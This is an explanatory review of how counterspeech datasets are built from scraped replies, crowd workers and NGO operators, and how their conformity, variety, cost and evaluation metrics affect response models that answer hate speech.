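# Crowdsourced, expert-written and scraped counterspeech datasets for training response models

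## What a counterspeech dataset contains and what it has to provide

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges hate speech without being abusive. Platforms usually delete hateful posts or suspend the accounts behind them, and both attract accusations of censorship, whereas counterspeech leaves the posts up. Several non-governmental organisations (NGOs) train staff and volunteers, known as operators, to write these replies. The work is slow and distressing, and there is far more hate speech than operators could answer by hand. Computer scientists have therefore built response models, which are language models that answer hateful messages with counterspeech, mostly in the hope of giving operators usable drafts. These models depend on datasets of hateful messages and replies to them.

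There is no agreed definition of hate speech, although the common ones all depend on group membership. *A Toolkit on Using Counterspeech to Tackle Online Hate Speech*, from The Future of Free Speech, gives the example of a child who tells her mother "I hate you", which is not hate speech because the feeling is about one person and not a kind of person. *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, by Benesch, Ruths and colleagues, limits the term to expressions of hatred against people because of their group identity. The United Nations definition is broader and covers any pejorative or discriminatory language about people on the basis of who they are. A sneer about a nationality is hate speech under the UN definition but arguably not under the narrower one, so two datasets of "hate speech" can contain rather different messages.

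Definitions of counterspeech differ mainly over whether it must be civil. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group, counts any direct response that seeks to undermine hateful or harmful speech, polite or not. Researchers in language technology mostly follow a stricter definition, a non-aggressive response that draws on credible evidence, factual arguments and other points of view. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) traces this definition to earlier work on dangerous speech. A dataset that follows it would exclude a furious insult aimed at a racist, which the looser definition would count as counterspeech, though poor. Many computing papers also use "counter-narrative" to mean counterspeech, although social scientists often keep that word for material that answers no particular post, such as a feminist essay that opposes misogyny in general.

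These datasets usually consist of pairs, each containing one hateful message and one response to it. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) gives a mild, invented example in which a post complains that immigrants are invading the country and taking its resources. A response might point to studies in which migrants, as a group, pay more into public funds than they take out. The same message with a different response would make a second pair. Some datasets also keep the surrounding comments, and a few contain whole dialogues.

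Researchers obtain counterspeech responses in three main ways. For scraped data, they collect replies that users have already posted on a platform. For crowdsourced data, they pay online workers without special training in counterspeech to write responses for the dataset. For expert-written data, NGO operators write responses for the dataset.

### What researchers do with pairs

Most response models are made by fine-tuning, which means training a general language model further on a set of examples. In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) did this with GPT-2, a 2019 model. They joined each message and its response into a single string, with markers at the start and end of each, and trained the model to predict each next word. To get an answer, they gave the model a new message between its markers and took the text it generated up to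 the marker that closes a response. One of their training sets had 5,366 message-response pairs and another had 26,320. Because the model is trained to predict the wording of the responses, habits that recur in them tend to reappear in its answers.

Prompting requires far fewer pairs. The user places a handful of them in the instructions to a general model, which follows their pattern without further training. Bonaldi and colleagues recommend several examples over one or none, together with specific instructions, since models given only a general request tend to denounce or correct the post. With so few examples, one bad pair makes the responses much worse.

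A system can also retrieve a stored reply from the dataset instead of generating one. One such system ranks the stored texts by the words they share with the new message, giving rare words more weight. Another compares the stereotypes that the messages imply. Retrieval lets people check every possible reply beforehand, but it helps little with a message unlike any in the dataset, and stored replies that cite figures go out of date.

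Finally, pairs serve as reference answers in a test. The researcher holds some pairs back, asks the model to answer their messages, and scores each output by how closely it resembles the stored response, either in shared word sequences or in estimated meaning. Tekiroğlu and colleagues point out that nobody can collect every acceptable reply to a message, so a good reply with different wording scores badly. In their own experiment, some responses also appeared in both the training and the test data, and models prone to copying outscored models that wrote something new.

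### Types of response

Researchers classify responses by type, according to what each response does. Most later work builds on the eight types in *Counterspeech on Twitter* (2016), a study of Twitter replies by Susan Benesch and colleagues for the Dangerous Speech Project. The last two types are tone and the use of images or other media. According to Chung and colleagues, Binny Mathew and colleagues dropped media in 2018 and split tone into positive tone and hostile language, and a team working with NGOs added counter-questions in 2019. The replies below are adapted from those Chung and colleagues wrote for the post about immigrants and resources.

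| Type | Origin | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts | 2016 list | Studies show that migrants overall pay in more than they take out. |
| Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction | 2016 list | Britain helped itself to a good deal from its colonies. |
| Warning of consequences | 2016 list | Posts like this can be illegal, and the police may take an interest. |
| Affiliation (common ground with the poster or the target) | 2016 list | I'm British too and times are hard, but immigrants didn't cost you your job. |
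| Denouncing | 2016 list | That is racist, and it isn't acceptable. |
| Humour or sarcasm | 2016 list | Imagine how the Spanish feel when you turn up on holiday. |
| Positive tone | 2018, from "tone" | Immigrants bring skills, and our hospitals could not run without them. |
| Hostile language | 2018, from "tone" | An insult aimed at the poster. |
| Counter-question | 2019 | Do you object to every immigrant, or only to those from poorer countries? |

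A single tweet can combine several types. The list includes hostile language, even though it breaks the strict definition of counterspeech, because Mathew's team was labelling replies that users had actually posted and needed a category for the angry ones.

### The writing guidelines

A response's type alone does not determine whether it is fit to send. To judge that, both Tekiroğlu's and Bonaldi's teams refer to the rules in Get the Trolls Out's *How to Counter Hate Speech on Twitter?*, a guide for civil society groups and individuals. Under these rules, a reply must not spread prejudice. It should challenge the message rather than the person, because a poster on the defensive may inflame the exchange and attract allies. It should use evidence from independent and reputable sources, and be careful with sarcasm and parody. Its tone should be civil and empathetic, with support for the people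 under attack and some attention to the anxieties behind the post. Conformity is the extent to which a response follows such rules.

A response can be free of insults and still fail to conform. Bonaldi and colleagues reproduce a response to a call for killing Jews that proposes converting them to another religion instead. The response disagrees with the post and contains no abuse, yet it accepts the premise that Jews ought to disappear. A person has to read the response to catch this, because a word filter would pass it.

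Much of the guide covers decisions that are not captured in the pairs. Get the Trolls Out advises people to report the post first, to reply promptly because answering an old tweet can revive it, to avoid giving publicity to fringe accounts with few followers, and not to work alone. Because every pair contains a reply, training only on pairs gives a model no examples in which it was better not to reply.

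Replies that follow the guidelines aren't necessarily effective, either. The guidelines call for evidence, but Benesch and colleagues observed that correcting facts usually fails to move the author of a hateful post, who tends to fit the new facts to the old conclusion. A dataset of polite replies citing statistics could therefore satisfy every guideline and still seldom change a poster's mind. Onlookers may benefit from corrections, though that is hard to prove. Benesch and colleagues did see students delete hateful tweets after alumni reminded them that employers could read them, but they caution that such warnings can escalate into threats and harassment. Bonaldi and colleagues cite evidence that empathetic replies reduce hate speech by a small amount.

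### The criteria for judging a dataset

Tekiroğlu and colleagues compare datasets by quantity, durability and quality, which they divide into conformity and variety. Realism is another criterion, and Bonaldi and colleagues record whether the exchanges are real, simulated or machine-made. Cost also matters to anyone paying for the work.

To gauge conformity, Tekiroğlu and colleagues drew 100 random pairs from each dataset, labelled the responses by type and counted the hostile ones. The type labels also roughly measure variety in meaning, which word counts don't capture. "Any source?" and "Do you have a link?" share no words, but both ask for evidence. A collection in which nearly all the responses denounce the post lacks variety, however differently they are worded. Variety matters in use as well as in training, because an operator who keeps posting the same argument loses credibility.

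Quantity is the number of counterspeech responses, which can be a small fraction of a dataset's advertised size. One collection of 20,000 tweets in Bonaldi and colleagues' inventory contains 116 such responses. A project may need anywhere from a few responses for a prompt to thousands for fine-tuning. Durability is whether the text can still be obtained later. Copyright restrictions have led many researchers to publish tweet identifiers instead of tweets, and some of the texts can no longer be retrieved.

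Realism is how closely a pair resembles an exchange that could occur on a platform, in length, style and what provoked the reply. It can conflict with conformity, since real users often answer hate with abuse. Cost covers money and the time spent per usable pair. A full count includes the work of writing, filtering and checking responses, and the effort of reaching an agreement with an NGO, which an hourly rate doesn't capture.

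### Measuring repetition, novelty and editing effort

Three of the standard measures come from outside counterspeech research. Bertoldi, Cettolo and Federico (2013), in *Cache-based Online Adaptation for Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation*, devised the repetition rate to gauge how far a document repeats itself, and Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico (2014), in *The Repetition Rate of Text as a Predictor of the Effectiveness*, restated it in clearer notation. The calculation uses a window of 1,000 words that slides along the text. In each window, V(n) is the number of different sequences of n words, and V(n,1) is the number of those that occur only once. Adding both counts over all windows gives the share of sequences that recur:

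R(n) = Σ [V(n) − V(n,1)] / Σ V(n)

The repetition rate is the geometric mean of this share for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words:

RR = [R(1) × R(2) × R(3) × R(4)]^(1/4)

The rate runs from 0, where nothing recurs within any window, to 1, where everything does, and papers usually print it as a percentage. In one set of news texts, Bertoldi and colleagues found recurrence of 22.14% for single words, 5.95% for two-word sequences, 1.15% for three and 0.24% for four, which gives a rate of 2.45%. The rate was 6.67% for their TED talks, and 11.89% and 14.88% for two portions of a software manual. Because the window has a fixed size, a corpus does not score higher just for being longer.

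Responses to the same message tend to resemble one another, so they push up the repetition rate if they fall into the same window. Tekiroğlu and colleagues therefore removed exact duplicates, shuffled the remaining replies and averaged the rate over five shuffles. Because duplicates are removed, a stock reply that a worker pasted under fifty messages counts only once, and the rate understates the repetition in a corpus with many copies.

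Novelty measures how much the wording of new texts differs from that of an older collection. Tekiroğlu and colleagues take the measure from Wang and Wan's *SentiGAN* (2018), a paper on generating text with a chosen sentiment. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. A text's novelty is 1 minus its highest Jaccard similarity to any text in the older collection, and a set's novelty is the average over its texts. A value near 0 means that the new texts reuse old wording almost entirely.

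Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) measures the effort of post-editing, which means correcting a machine-written draft. It is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the draft into the corrected version, divided by the number of words in the corrected version. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a sequence of words.

Suppose a model answers the post about immigrants with "Migrants never use public services, so this claim is false." An operator sees that the first half is untrue and changes it to "Migrants also fund public services, so this claim is false." Two of the ten words have changed, so HTER is 2/10, or 0.2. The two versions have eight words in common out of twelve distinct words in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67, and the novelty of the corrected version against the draft is about 0.33.

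Four edits would have brought the draft to 0.4, the limit of acceptable effort that Tekiroğlu and colleagues adopt from *Coping with the Subjectivity of Human Judgements in MT Quality Estimation* (Turchi, Negri and Federico, 2013). An older guideline had told translators to start afresh only when more than 70% of a draft needed editing. Turchi and colleagues objected that a raw count ignores where the errors fall, since a draft whose first 30% is sound may take less work than one with half its words right but scattered. In *Data-driven annotation of binary MT quality estimation corpora* (2014), the same three researchers again put the useful limit well below the guideline. This evidence all comes from translation, so applying the limit to counterspeech is an assumption. HTER also doesn't measure how serious an error is. The two-word correction above replaced a falsehood that could have discredited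 the whole reply. And HTER covers only the drafts that operators chose to correct, so the average can be low even when they discarded many others.

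## Collecting replies that people have already posted

To build a scraped dataset, a team finds hateful posts, gathers the replies, and reads them to pick out the counterspeech, which is often a minority. Nobody has to write new replies, but the team then has to clean the existing ones and decide what it can safely publish.

### Finding hateful posts

Counterspeech has few distinctive words, so most teams search for hate first and then collect the replies. The simplest search uses a template. In *Analyzing the hate and counter speech accounts on Twitter*, Mathew, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for tweets made up of "I", an optional intensifier, "hate" or a synonym, and the name of a group, and found about 578,000. Of the English ones, 13,321 had at least two replies. The team read these and judged only 558 to be hateful under Twitter's rules. Those 558 tweets had 1,711 replies, of which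 1,290 were counterspeech. The team therefore read nearly twelve texts for every counterspeech reply it obtained, and at least two people read each text.

A template finds only people who announce their hatred. It would miss a post claiming that some minority is taking over the country, and in *CONAN*, Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2019) criticised the Twitter corpus for this narrow coverage. Word lists find a wider range of posts. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) started from 1,726 hateful words and retrieved Reddit comments containing at least one of them. They paired each such comment with the comment above it and with every reply below it, which gave 6,846 pairs. A hateful word was a weak sign of hate speech, since annotators labelled 45% of the replies that contained one as hate speech and 19% as counterspeech.

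Known hateful posts can also serve as search queries. Albanyan and Blanco (2022), in *Pinpointing Fine-Grained Relationships between Hateful Tweets and Replies*, took tweets that earlier researchers had labelled hateful or offensive and searched Twitter for similar ones. The search returned 8,127 tweets with 72,000 replies. Automatic filters removed tweets that a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) did not rate as hateful or offensive, tweets that barely overlapped with the query, very short replies and retweets. That left about 14,000 replies. The researchers then checked tweets by hand until they had 5,000 replies to 310 hateful tweets. A response model fine-tuned on this corpus would therefore learn from many replies to few hateful messages.

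For *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018) searched YouTube for phrases like "I hate" and chose videos that attacked Jews, Black people or LGBT people. They labelled 13,924 comments posted directly under the videos, leaving out replies to comments because these tended to drift off topic and turn personal. Nearly half the labelled comments were counterspeech. Because the comments respond to videos, someone must transcribe or summarise the videos before the pairs can be used to train a response model that takes text as input.

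Researchers can also collect tweets by account. Garland, Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues did this in *Countering hate on social media* (2020), using a conflict on German Twitter between Reconquista Germanica, an organised hate group, and Reconquista Internet, which formed in April 2018 to oppose it. Members often displayed recognisable badges or slogans in their profiles. The researchers downloaded the members' tweets and labelled each one by its author's group, without having to read them individually. This produced 4,689,294 "hate" tweets from 2,120 accounts and 4,323,881 "counterspeech" tweets from 1,472 accounts. But members also tweeted about other things, as the researchers acknowledge, and their timelines don't match hateful tweets with replies. The corpus is therefore much better suited to training a classifier than a response model.

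The table compares the corpora in which people labelled individual replies. Its last row is an unfiltered sample from *Just Collect, Don’t Filter* (Möhle, Orlikowski and Cimiano, 2023), which monitored the threads under tweets by 12 German-speaking politicians, journalists and activists.

| Corpus | Starting point | Texts labelled | Counterspeech | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues, Twitter | "I hate" templates | 1,711 | 1,290 | 75% |
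| Mathew and colleagues, YouTube | Hateful videos | 13,924 | 6,898 | 50% |
| Yu and colleagues, Reddit | List of hateful words | 6,846 | 1,622 | 24% |
| Albanyan and Blanco, Twitter | Tweets similar to known hateful ones | 5,652 | 1,149 | 20% |
| Möhle and colleagues, German Twitter | Threads under 12 public figures | 810 | about 60 | 7% |

The choice of posts probably affects the share of counterspeech more than the platform does. Mathew's team suggested that Twitter users oppose hate more often than YouTube users because Twitter is more public, but that can't fully explain the difference, since Albanyan and Blanco found a share of only 20% on Twitter. Someone who declares hatred of a named group invites contradiction, whereas Albanyan and Blanco's hateful tweets include crude sexual taunts that people answered with more taunts. Möhle and colleagues' figure, the lowest, is a share of all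 tweets in a thread, including those that answered nothing abusive.

### Labelling the replies

The labelling effort is easiest to estimate for the Reddit corpus. Yu and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, at $0.05 a label, and collected five labels for each reply. For 6,846 replies that comes to about $1,700 in pay, or just over a dollar for each counterspeech reply found. In their pilot study a label took about ten seconds, which implies roughly 95 hours of work. These estimates leave out the marketplace's fees and a second round of labelling that the researchers ran for analysis. The workers only sorted the replies and did not clean them or compare them with an NGO's guidelines.

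Crowdsourced labels need checking. Yu and colleagues blocked workers who answered implausibly fast, then discarded the least reliable workers' labels, one worker at a time, until the remaining workers agreed well enough. Of the 6,846 pairs, 2,095 still fell short of their standard, and they kept these as a separate, lower-grade set.

Smaller teams labelled their own data and reported Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance (0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Kappa was 0.80 for the YouTube comments, 0.64 for Albanyan and Blanco's replies and only 0.46 for the Twitter replies of Mathew's team. The two annotators of the Twitter replies agreed on 81% of them, but three-quarters of those replies were counterspeech, so two people assigning labels at random in that proportion would have agreed about 63% of the time.

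Annotators also need to see the post that a reply answers. When Yu and colleagues showed replies alone to a separate group of workers, the workers recognised only 26% of the counterspeech. Labelling by group membership is also less reliable for counterspeech. Garland and colleagues trained a classifier on their group labels and asked 55 German-speaking judges to rate 5,000 tweets on a scale from counterspeech to hate. The classifier's scores correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.96 for tweets classed as hate, but at 0.75 for tweets classed as counterspeech, which the judges often took for neutral remarks.

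### Whether filtering saves work

At the 7% rate in the German threads, a team would have to label about 13,400 tweets to find 1,000 counterspeech replies. Möhle and colleagues therefore tested whether automatic filters could reduce this work, using 85,942 tweets they had collected over eleven days in November 2022. One filter kept conversations that contained a word from a list of 11,295 abusive terms. The other kept conversations in which a classifier trained on Yu and colleagues' Reddit comments detected counterspeech. The first author labelled 200 conversations from each filtered set and 200 from the unfiltered one.

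The samples differed in size, so the researchers repeatedly drew 810 tweets at random from each and averaged the counts. They estimated 60 counterspeech tweets without a filter (95% confidence interval 46 to 76), 82 with the word list (65 to 100) and 86 with the classifier (69 to 103). Because the intervals overlap, they concluded that filtering was probably not worth the added complexity.

That conclusion is a little too firm, because intervals can overlap even when the difference between two estimates is significant. Judging from the published intervals, the classifier's gain of 25 tweets is about 2.2 times its standard error, which would usually be significant in a direct test. However, tweets from the same conversation are not independent, so the intervals understate the real uncertainty, and one person did all the labelling. If the gain is real, collecting 1,000 replies would mean reading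 about 9,500 tweets with the classifier instead of about 13,400. The classifier scored only 0.45 out of 1 at detecting counterspeech in its own English test data, so a better one might help more.

The team had picked accounts that attract abuse, so even the unfiltered sample wasn't a random sample of Twitter. They acknowledge that a random collection might contain less counterspeech, which would make a filter more useful. It therefore makes sense to choose the accounts or threads carefully first, and to add a filter only if a small trial shows a gain.

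### Abusive replies and how to clean them

Many replies that annotators accept as counterspeech are abusive. Annotators found hostile language in 40% of the counterspeech in the YouTube corpus and 28% in Mathew's Twitter corpus. In Albanyan and Blanco's corpus, 38% of the counterspeech attacked the author of the hateful tweet, and only 21% gave any reason for disagreeing. Around 240 of the 5,652 replies that the annotators read were counterspeech that gave a reason. A response model fine-tuned on the hostile replies would learn to insult people.

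Removing insults doesn't make every remaining reply usable. One reply in Mathew's Twitter corpus corrects a tweet about Muslim immigration by giving one man's country and year of birth. That was a sensible answer to a post about a specific event, but a model that learned to imitate it could invent biographical details. About 11% of the counterspeech tweets in the same corpus also included an image or a video, which a text-only dataset loses.

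For *DisCGen* (2023), Hassan and Alikhani collected replies from Reddit for use in generating counterspeech, and removed profanity and first-person references. According to Bonaldi and colleagues, the cleaning was manual, and the dataset of 3,900 items contains 250 counterspeech replies. Removing the profanity brings the replies closer to the NGO guidelines. Removing the first-person references keeps a response model from copying statements that would be false coming from a model, such as "I'm Muslim, but I don't hate Christians."

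Affiliation (claiming common ground) often depends on the first person, and it received more likes than any other type of counterspeech in the YouTube corpus. By removing phrases like "I'm a Christian too", this cleaning may remove the part that readers responded to. Editing also makes the replies less like what people posted, which loses some of the realism that justified scraping them.

### Deleted posts and exposed authors

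When a team publishes only tweet identifiers, anyone who wants the texts has to download them again, and some tweets will no longer be online. Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mathew's Twitter corpus, released the year before, had already lost more than 60% of its tweet-reply pairs. A pair is lost if either tweet is missing, so if each tweet had a 63% chance of still being online, independently of the other, only about 40% of the pairs would remain. Albanyan and Blanco had the same problem with two older collections of hateful tweets that had kept their identifiers. So many tweets were gone that they could recover only 652 pairs.

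The losses are unlikely to be random, since platforms and embarrassed users have more reason to delete a vicious post than a mild one. Some posts are deleted before anyone collects the data. Mathew and colleagues noted that around 80% of their hateful tweets dated from before December 2017, about when Twitter began to enforce stricter rules, and had evidently escaped enforcement. A corpus like this may therefore contain few of the posts that moderators would remove first, which limits what a response model can learn from it.

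Publishing the full text would prevent the loss but put the people who replied at risk. Bonaldi and colleagues warn that someone could search for the wording of an activist's reply, find the account and attack its owner. Yu and colleagues replaced user names with placeholders, but the text itself can still be searched for. Partly because of this danger, Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues built CONAN by asking NGO operators to write replies to simulated posts instead of collecting their real online activity. According to Möhle and colleagues, Garland's team kept its corpus private because the data was so sensitive.

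Möhle and colleagues released only tweet identifiers, so that users could still withdraw a tweet by deleting it. They also argued that people who reply to politicians expect a large audience. This is reasonable, but people who expect their replies to be read in a thread may not expect to appear on a list of people who oppose hate speech. An identifier also leads to the user's account for as long as the tweet stays up. Publishing rewritten replies without identifiers would avoid losing data when tweets are deleted and remove the easiest way to trace people. Hassan and Alikhani's editing partly does this, though a light edit may leave enough of the original wording to find the reply by searching.

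### Getting access to the platforms

The older corpora depended on access that may no longer exist. Mathew and colleagues collected tweets with a web-scraping script because Twitter's API, its official interface for programs, offered no direct way to fetch the replies to a given tweet. Yu and colleagues took their comments from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. In November 2022, Möhle and colleagues could still stream tweets through the API as people posted them. Chung and colleagues noted in their 2023 review that most scraped corpora came from Twitter because its API was easy to use, and that access was already getting harder.

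Before budgeting for scraping, a new project should check whether the current terms of X (formerly Twitter), Reddit or YouTube allow it to collect posts by program, share the texts rather than only identifiers, and train a model on them. Permission for one of these does not imply permission for the others. Reusing a published corpus avoids the collection work, and according to *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2025), a review of 74 studies, recent research relies heavily on a small set of older datasets. However, slang, events and targets of hate have changed since people wrote the replies in those datasets.

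### What happened after a reply

Scraped replies can be collected along with the reactions they received, which don't exist for responses written for a dataset because nobody posts them. In the YouTube corpus, counterspeech comments received 3.0 likes on average, against 1.73 for the other comments. Mathew and colleagues also took ten comments of each response type for each of the three targeted groups and checked whether the people who replied to them agreed. Under videos attacking Jews, 71% of the replies to warnings of consequences agreed with the counterspeaker, compared with 27% under videos attacking LGBT people. For affiliation, agreement was 51% under videos attacking Jews and about 1% under those attacking Black people. With only ten comments behind each percentage, one popular or unpopular comment could shift the results substantially, so they are better treated as a reason not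 to assume that one type of response works everywhere.

Albanyan, Hassan and Blanco (2023), in *Not All Counterhate Tweets Elicit the Same Replies*, studied 2,621 replies to counterspeech on Twitter and found that 51% disagreed with it. Of these, 40% supported the original hateful tweet. A team could use such records to choose training examples, such as by leaving out counterspeech that mostly provoked more hate. But likes and agreement come from whoever happened to be reading, and they don't show whether the person who posted the hateful tweet reconsidered.

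Garland and colleagues applied their classifier to 137,725 German Twitter conversations from 2013 to 2018. After Reconquista Internet became active in May 2018, the share of counterspeech rose, and hate speech became less common and less extreme. In the six months before the group formed, conversations with many counterspeech tweets attracted much more hate, and in the six months afterwards counterspeech attracted less. This fits the idea that organised counterspeech works better than isolated replies, but there was no comparison group, and other things changed in Germany that year. The classifier was also trained on counterspeech by the group's own members, so it may have been better at detecting their tweets than those of the unorganised users before them.

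## Commissioning responses from crowd workers

Paying online workers to write counterspeech avoids some problems with scraping, since researchers can forbid insults in advance and don't depend on public posts. But workers paid by the task have an incentive to write quickly, and in one of the earliest large crowdsourced collections, more than a quarter of the responses were copies of other responses.

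### The Reddit and Gab task

For *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) commissioned responses to conversations on Reddit and on Gab, a social network that attracted many people Twitter had blocked. From Reddit they took the 200 "hottest" submissions in each of ten forums with a toxic reputation and searched the comments for hateful keywords. On Gab they searched every post from October 2018. They rebuilt the conversation around each match so workers could see what came before and after it, and dropped conversations of more than 20 comments to limit the reading.

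Three Mechanical Turk workers read each conversation, and each assignment contained five conversations. Workers had to live in one of six English-speaking countries and have had more than 95% of their earlier work on the site accepted. They read Facebook's definition of hate speech and marked the hateful comments. If they found any, they wrote a response of up to 140 characters meant to restrain the people who posted them. The instructions banned hate speech in the response and gave examples of responses that would be rejected, including ones that were too general, such as "Please do not say that".

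A comment counted as hateful if at least two of the three workers had marked it, and the team kept a worker's response only if that worker's marking agreed with the majority's. This rule kept about 89% of the possible responses on Reddit and 94% on Gab. It removes responses from people who misread the conversation, but it doesn't test the response itself, so a worker who correctly spotted the hate speech and then pasted in a stock phrase would pass.

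The 926 workers whose answers the team accepted produced the following:

| | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,020 | 11,825 |
| Conversations containing hate speech | 3,847 | 11,169 |
| Responses | 10,243 | 31,487 |
| Unique responses | 7,641 | 21,747 |
| Share of responses that are surplus copies | 25% | 31% |

### Stock phrases and what models made of them

Even the unique responses are more alike than the count suggests, because counting exact duplicates misses shared templates. Workers most often named the offending word and asked the user to stop using it. They also often classified the post as racist, sexist or homophobic, sometimes opened with a sympathetic phrase before objecting, and sometimes told the user to read about the subject. One response called slurs "unacceptable in our discourse" because they demean and insult others, and two of the models that Qian and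 colleagues trained reproduced that sentence almost word for word with a different slur and group.

The researchers trained three models. The first, Seq2Seq, generated a response to the conversation word by word. The second, a variational autoencoder (VAE), added a random element to the same design. The third used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good output. The reward was higher when another model could predict the conversation from the response, which discouraged responses that would fit any post.

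They scored the models by comparing each output with the responses workers had written for the same conversation. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in the reference response, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with that of each text. METEOR matches individual words, including those with the same stem or meaning. It gives most weight to how much of the reference the output covers, and lowers the score if the matches are scattered.

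Suppose a worker wrote "Please do not use derogatory language for people with disabilities", and a model answered "Please do not use derogatory language." Every word sequence in the answer occurs in the worker's response, so only its shortness lowers its BLEU score, which is about 51 out of 100. ROUGE-L is 75 if it weights precision and recall equally, and METEOR is about 62 by its original formula. The model would get the same scores here even if it gave this answer to every post.

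Qian and colleagues tried that sentence on all the Gab test data. The table compares its scores with those of the trained models, which received only the hateful posts in each conversation.

| Response to the Gab test data | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 15.0 | 34.2 | 23.6 |
| VAE | 12.4 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.5 | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| "Please do not use derogatory language." every time | 4.2 | 20.4 | 18.2 |

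The fixed sentence gets 76% of the best METEOR score, 60% of the best ROUGE-L score and 28% of the best BLEU score, even though it is the same for every post. BLEU is the strictest of the three here, partly because the sentence is so short. The sentence is barely more specific than the instructions' example of what not to write.

The trained models reproduced the same pattern. The VAE generated objections to a slur for people with mental disabilities across a large part of the Gab test data, even in response to an anti-Arab post that had nothing to do with disability, probably because insults aimed at disabled people were the largest category in the Gab data. The reinforcement-learning model generated a reply saying that a post broke "our Community Guidelines", as a moderator would. An ordinary user or an NGO operator could not truthfully send that reply.

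The automatic scores hardly separated the three models, but workers who were shown the models' answers to Gab conversations chose the reinforcement-learning model's as the most effective 41.6% of the time, against 22.4% for Seq2Seq and 20.0% for the VAE. When the researchers added human-written responses to the choice, workers preferred those at least 70% of the time. So the crowdsourced responses were better than anything the 2019 models generated after training on them. Automatic scores on such repetitive data are weak evidence of whether a model has learned to answer a particular post.

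### How CrowdCounter changed the task

Saha, Datta and colleagues (2024) also hired Mechanical Turk workers for *CROWDCOUNTER*, but designed the task to prevent this kind of repetition. They took hateful and offensive Gab posts from an existing collection and removed those with fewer than ten non-slur words, because a post that is nearly all slurs invites a stock denunciation. They then randomly sampled 1,325 of the remaining 7,474 posts.

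Crowd workers needed an approval rate of 93% and more than 1,000 accepted tasks to be considered as writers. In a pilot, each candidate answered ten hateful posts from earlier datasets, and a researcher with more than five years' experience in counterspeech checked whether the responses were relevant and of the right type. To pass, candidates had to write good responses to at least eight of the ten posts. Of the 194 people who took part, 91 passed and 44 went on to write for the dataset.

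In the main task, the team chose three of six response types for each post and gave each type to a different writer. The types were warning of consequences, shaming, empathy or affiliation, humour, pointing out a contradiction, and asking a question. The team banned hostile responses. It also left out facts as a type, reasoning that corrections seldom persuade, but writers could still include facts.

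The web page accepted a response only if it had more than five words, satisfied an open-source grammar checker, and was not too similar to any response that had already occurred more than ten times. To measure similarity, a language model converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and the writer had to try again if it was above 0.95. After every batch of 50 posts, the expert read three samples, and the team dropped some writers whose work was still poor.

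The paper gives two totals for the dataset, 3,425 pairs in the abstract and 3,435 in the data description. The second is probably correct, since it equals the sum of the training set (2,147 pairs) and the test set (1,288). The dataset would have 3,975 pairs if every post had three responses, but some writers never supplied theirs.

Saha and colleagues compared their dataset with equally large samples of the Gab and Reddit data:

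| Measure | CrowdCounter | Gab | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 20.65 | 15.54 | 16.03 |
| Variety in meaning | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Counter-argument score | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Variety here is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between responses. The last two rows show a classifier's average confidence that a response argued against the post or was toxic.

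The gain in variety is the most convincing, because writers who have to joke, question or sympathise can't all denounce the post in the same words. The difference in length is harder to credit to the new design, since the earlier workers had only 140 characters. The counter-argument scores may also be unfair to the older data. CrowdCounter reports 41,580 Gab pairs, although the workers wrote only 31,487 responses, so it seems to pair one response with several hateful posts from the same conversation. In one Reddit conversation, a worker answered an antisemitic comment by recommending reading about the Holocaust, which would make no sense as a reply to the earlier comment about left-wing teachers. Toxicity did not improve, despite the screening and the ban on hostility.

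The design also introduced a new source of repetition, because writers saw two sample responses for each type and the samples' wording recurs in the data. The five most distinctive words in CrowdCounter's warnings are "online", "banned", "permanent", "choose" and "remember". The first four occur in the two sample warnings, one of which advises choosing one's words carefully because online communication is permanent. The five most distinctive words in the questions ("comment", "wonder", "make", "facts" and "vague") all occur in a single sample question. The similarity check did not prevent this because it ignored a response until it had occurred more than ten times, and then blocked only close copies. Showing each writer a different set of samples, or removing the samples after the pilot, would probably reduce the repetition.

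### What the work pays

Saha and colleagues paid workers $1 per completed task, or 20 cents in the pilot. The paper doesn't give a price per response, but the task page showed ten posts. If each task was one such page, workers earned about 10 cents per response, or 2 cents in the pilot, and all 3,435 responses cost less than $350 before Amazon's fees.

The hourly wage depends on how fast people write. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, timed ten volunteers, most of whom had never written counterspeech. Without help, they averaged 2.52 minutes per response. At that speed, a ten-post task takes 25 minutes and pays about $2.40 an hour. The volunteers had no reason to hurry, and practised workers are probably much quicker. But a worker would have to read, judge and answer each post in 50 seconds to earn even the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an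 hour.

Ping, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Counter*, paid participants $12 an hour through the research recruitment platform Prolific. Each of the 458 American participants wrote responses to three hateful posts and filled in a questionnaire, taking 15 minutes on average. At 2.52 minutes each, a response costs about 50 cents, so a dataset the size of CrowdCounter would cost around $1,700 and take 144 hours to write.

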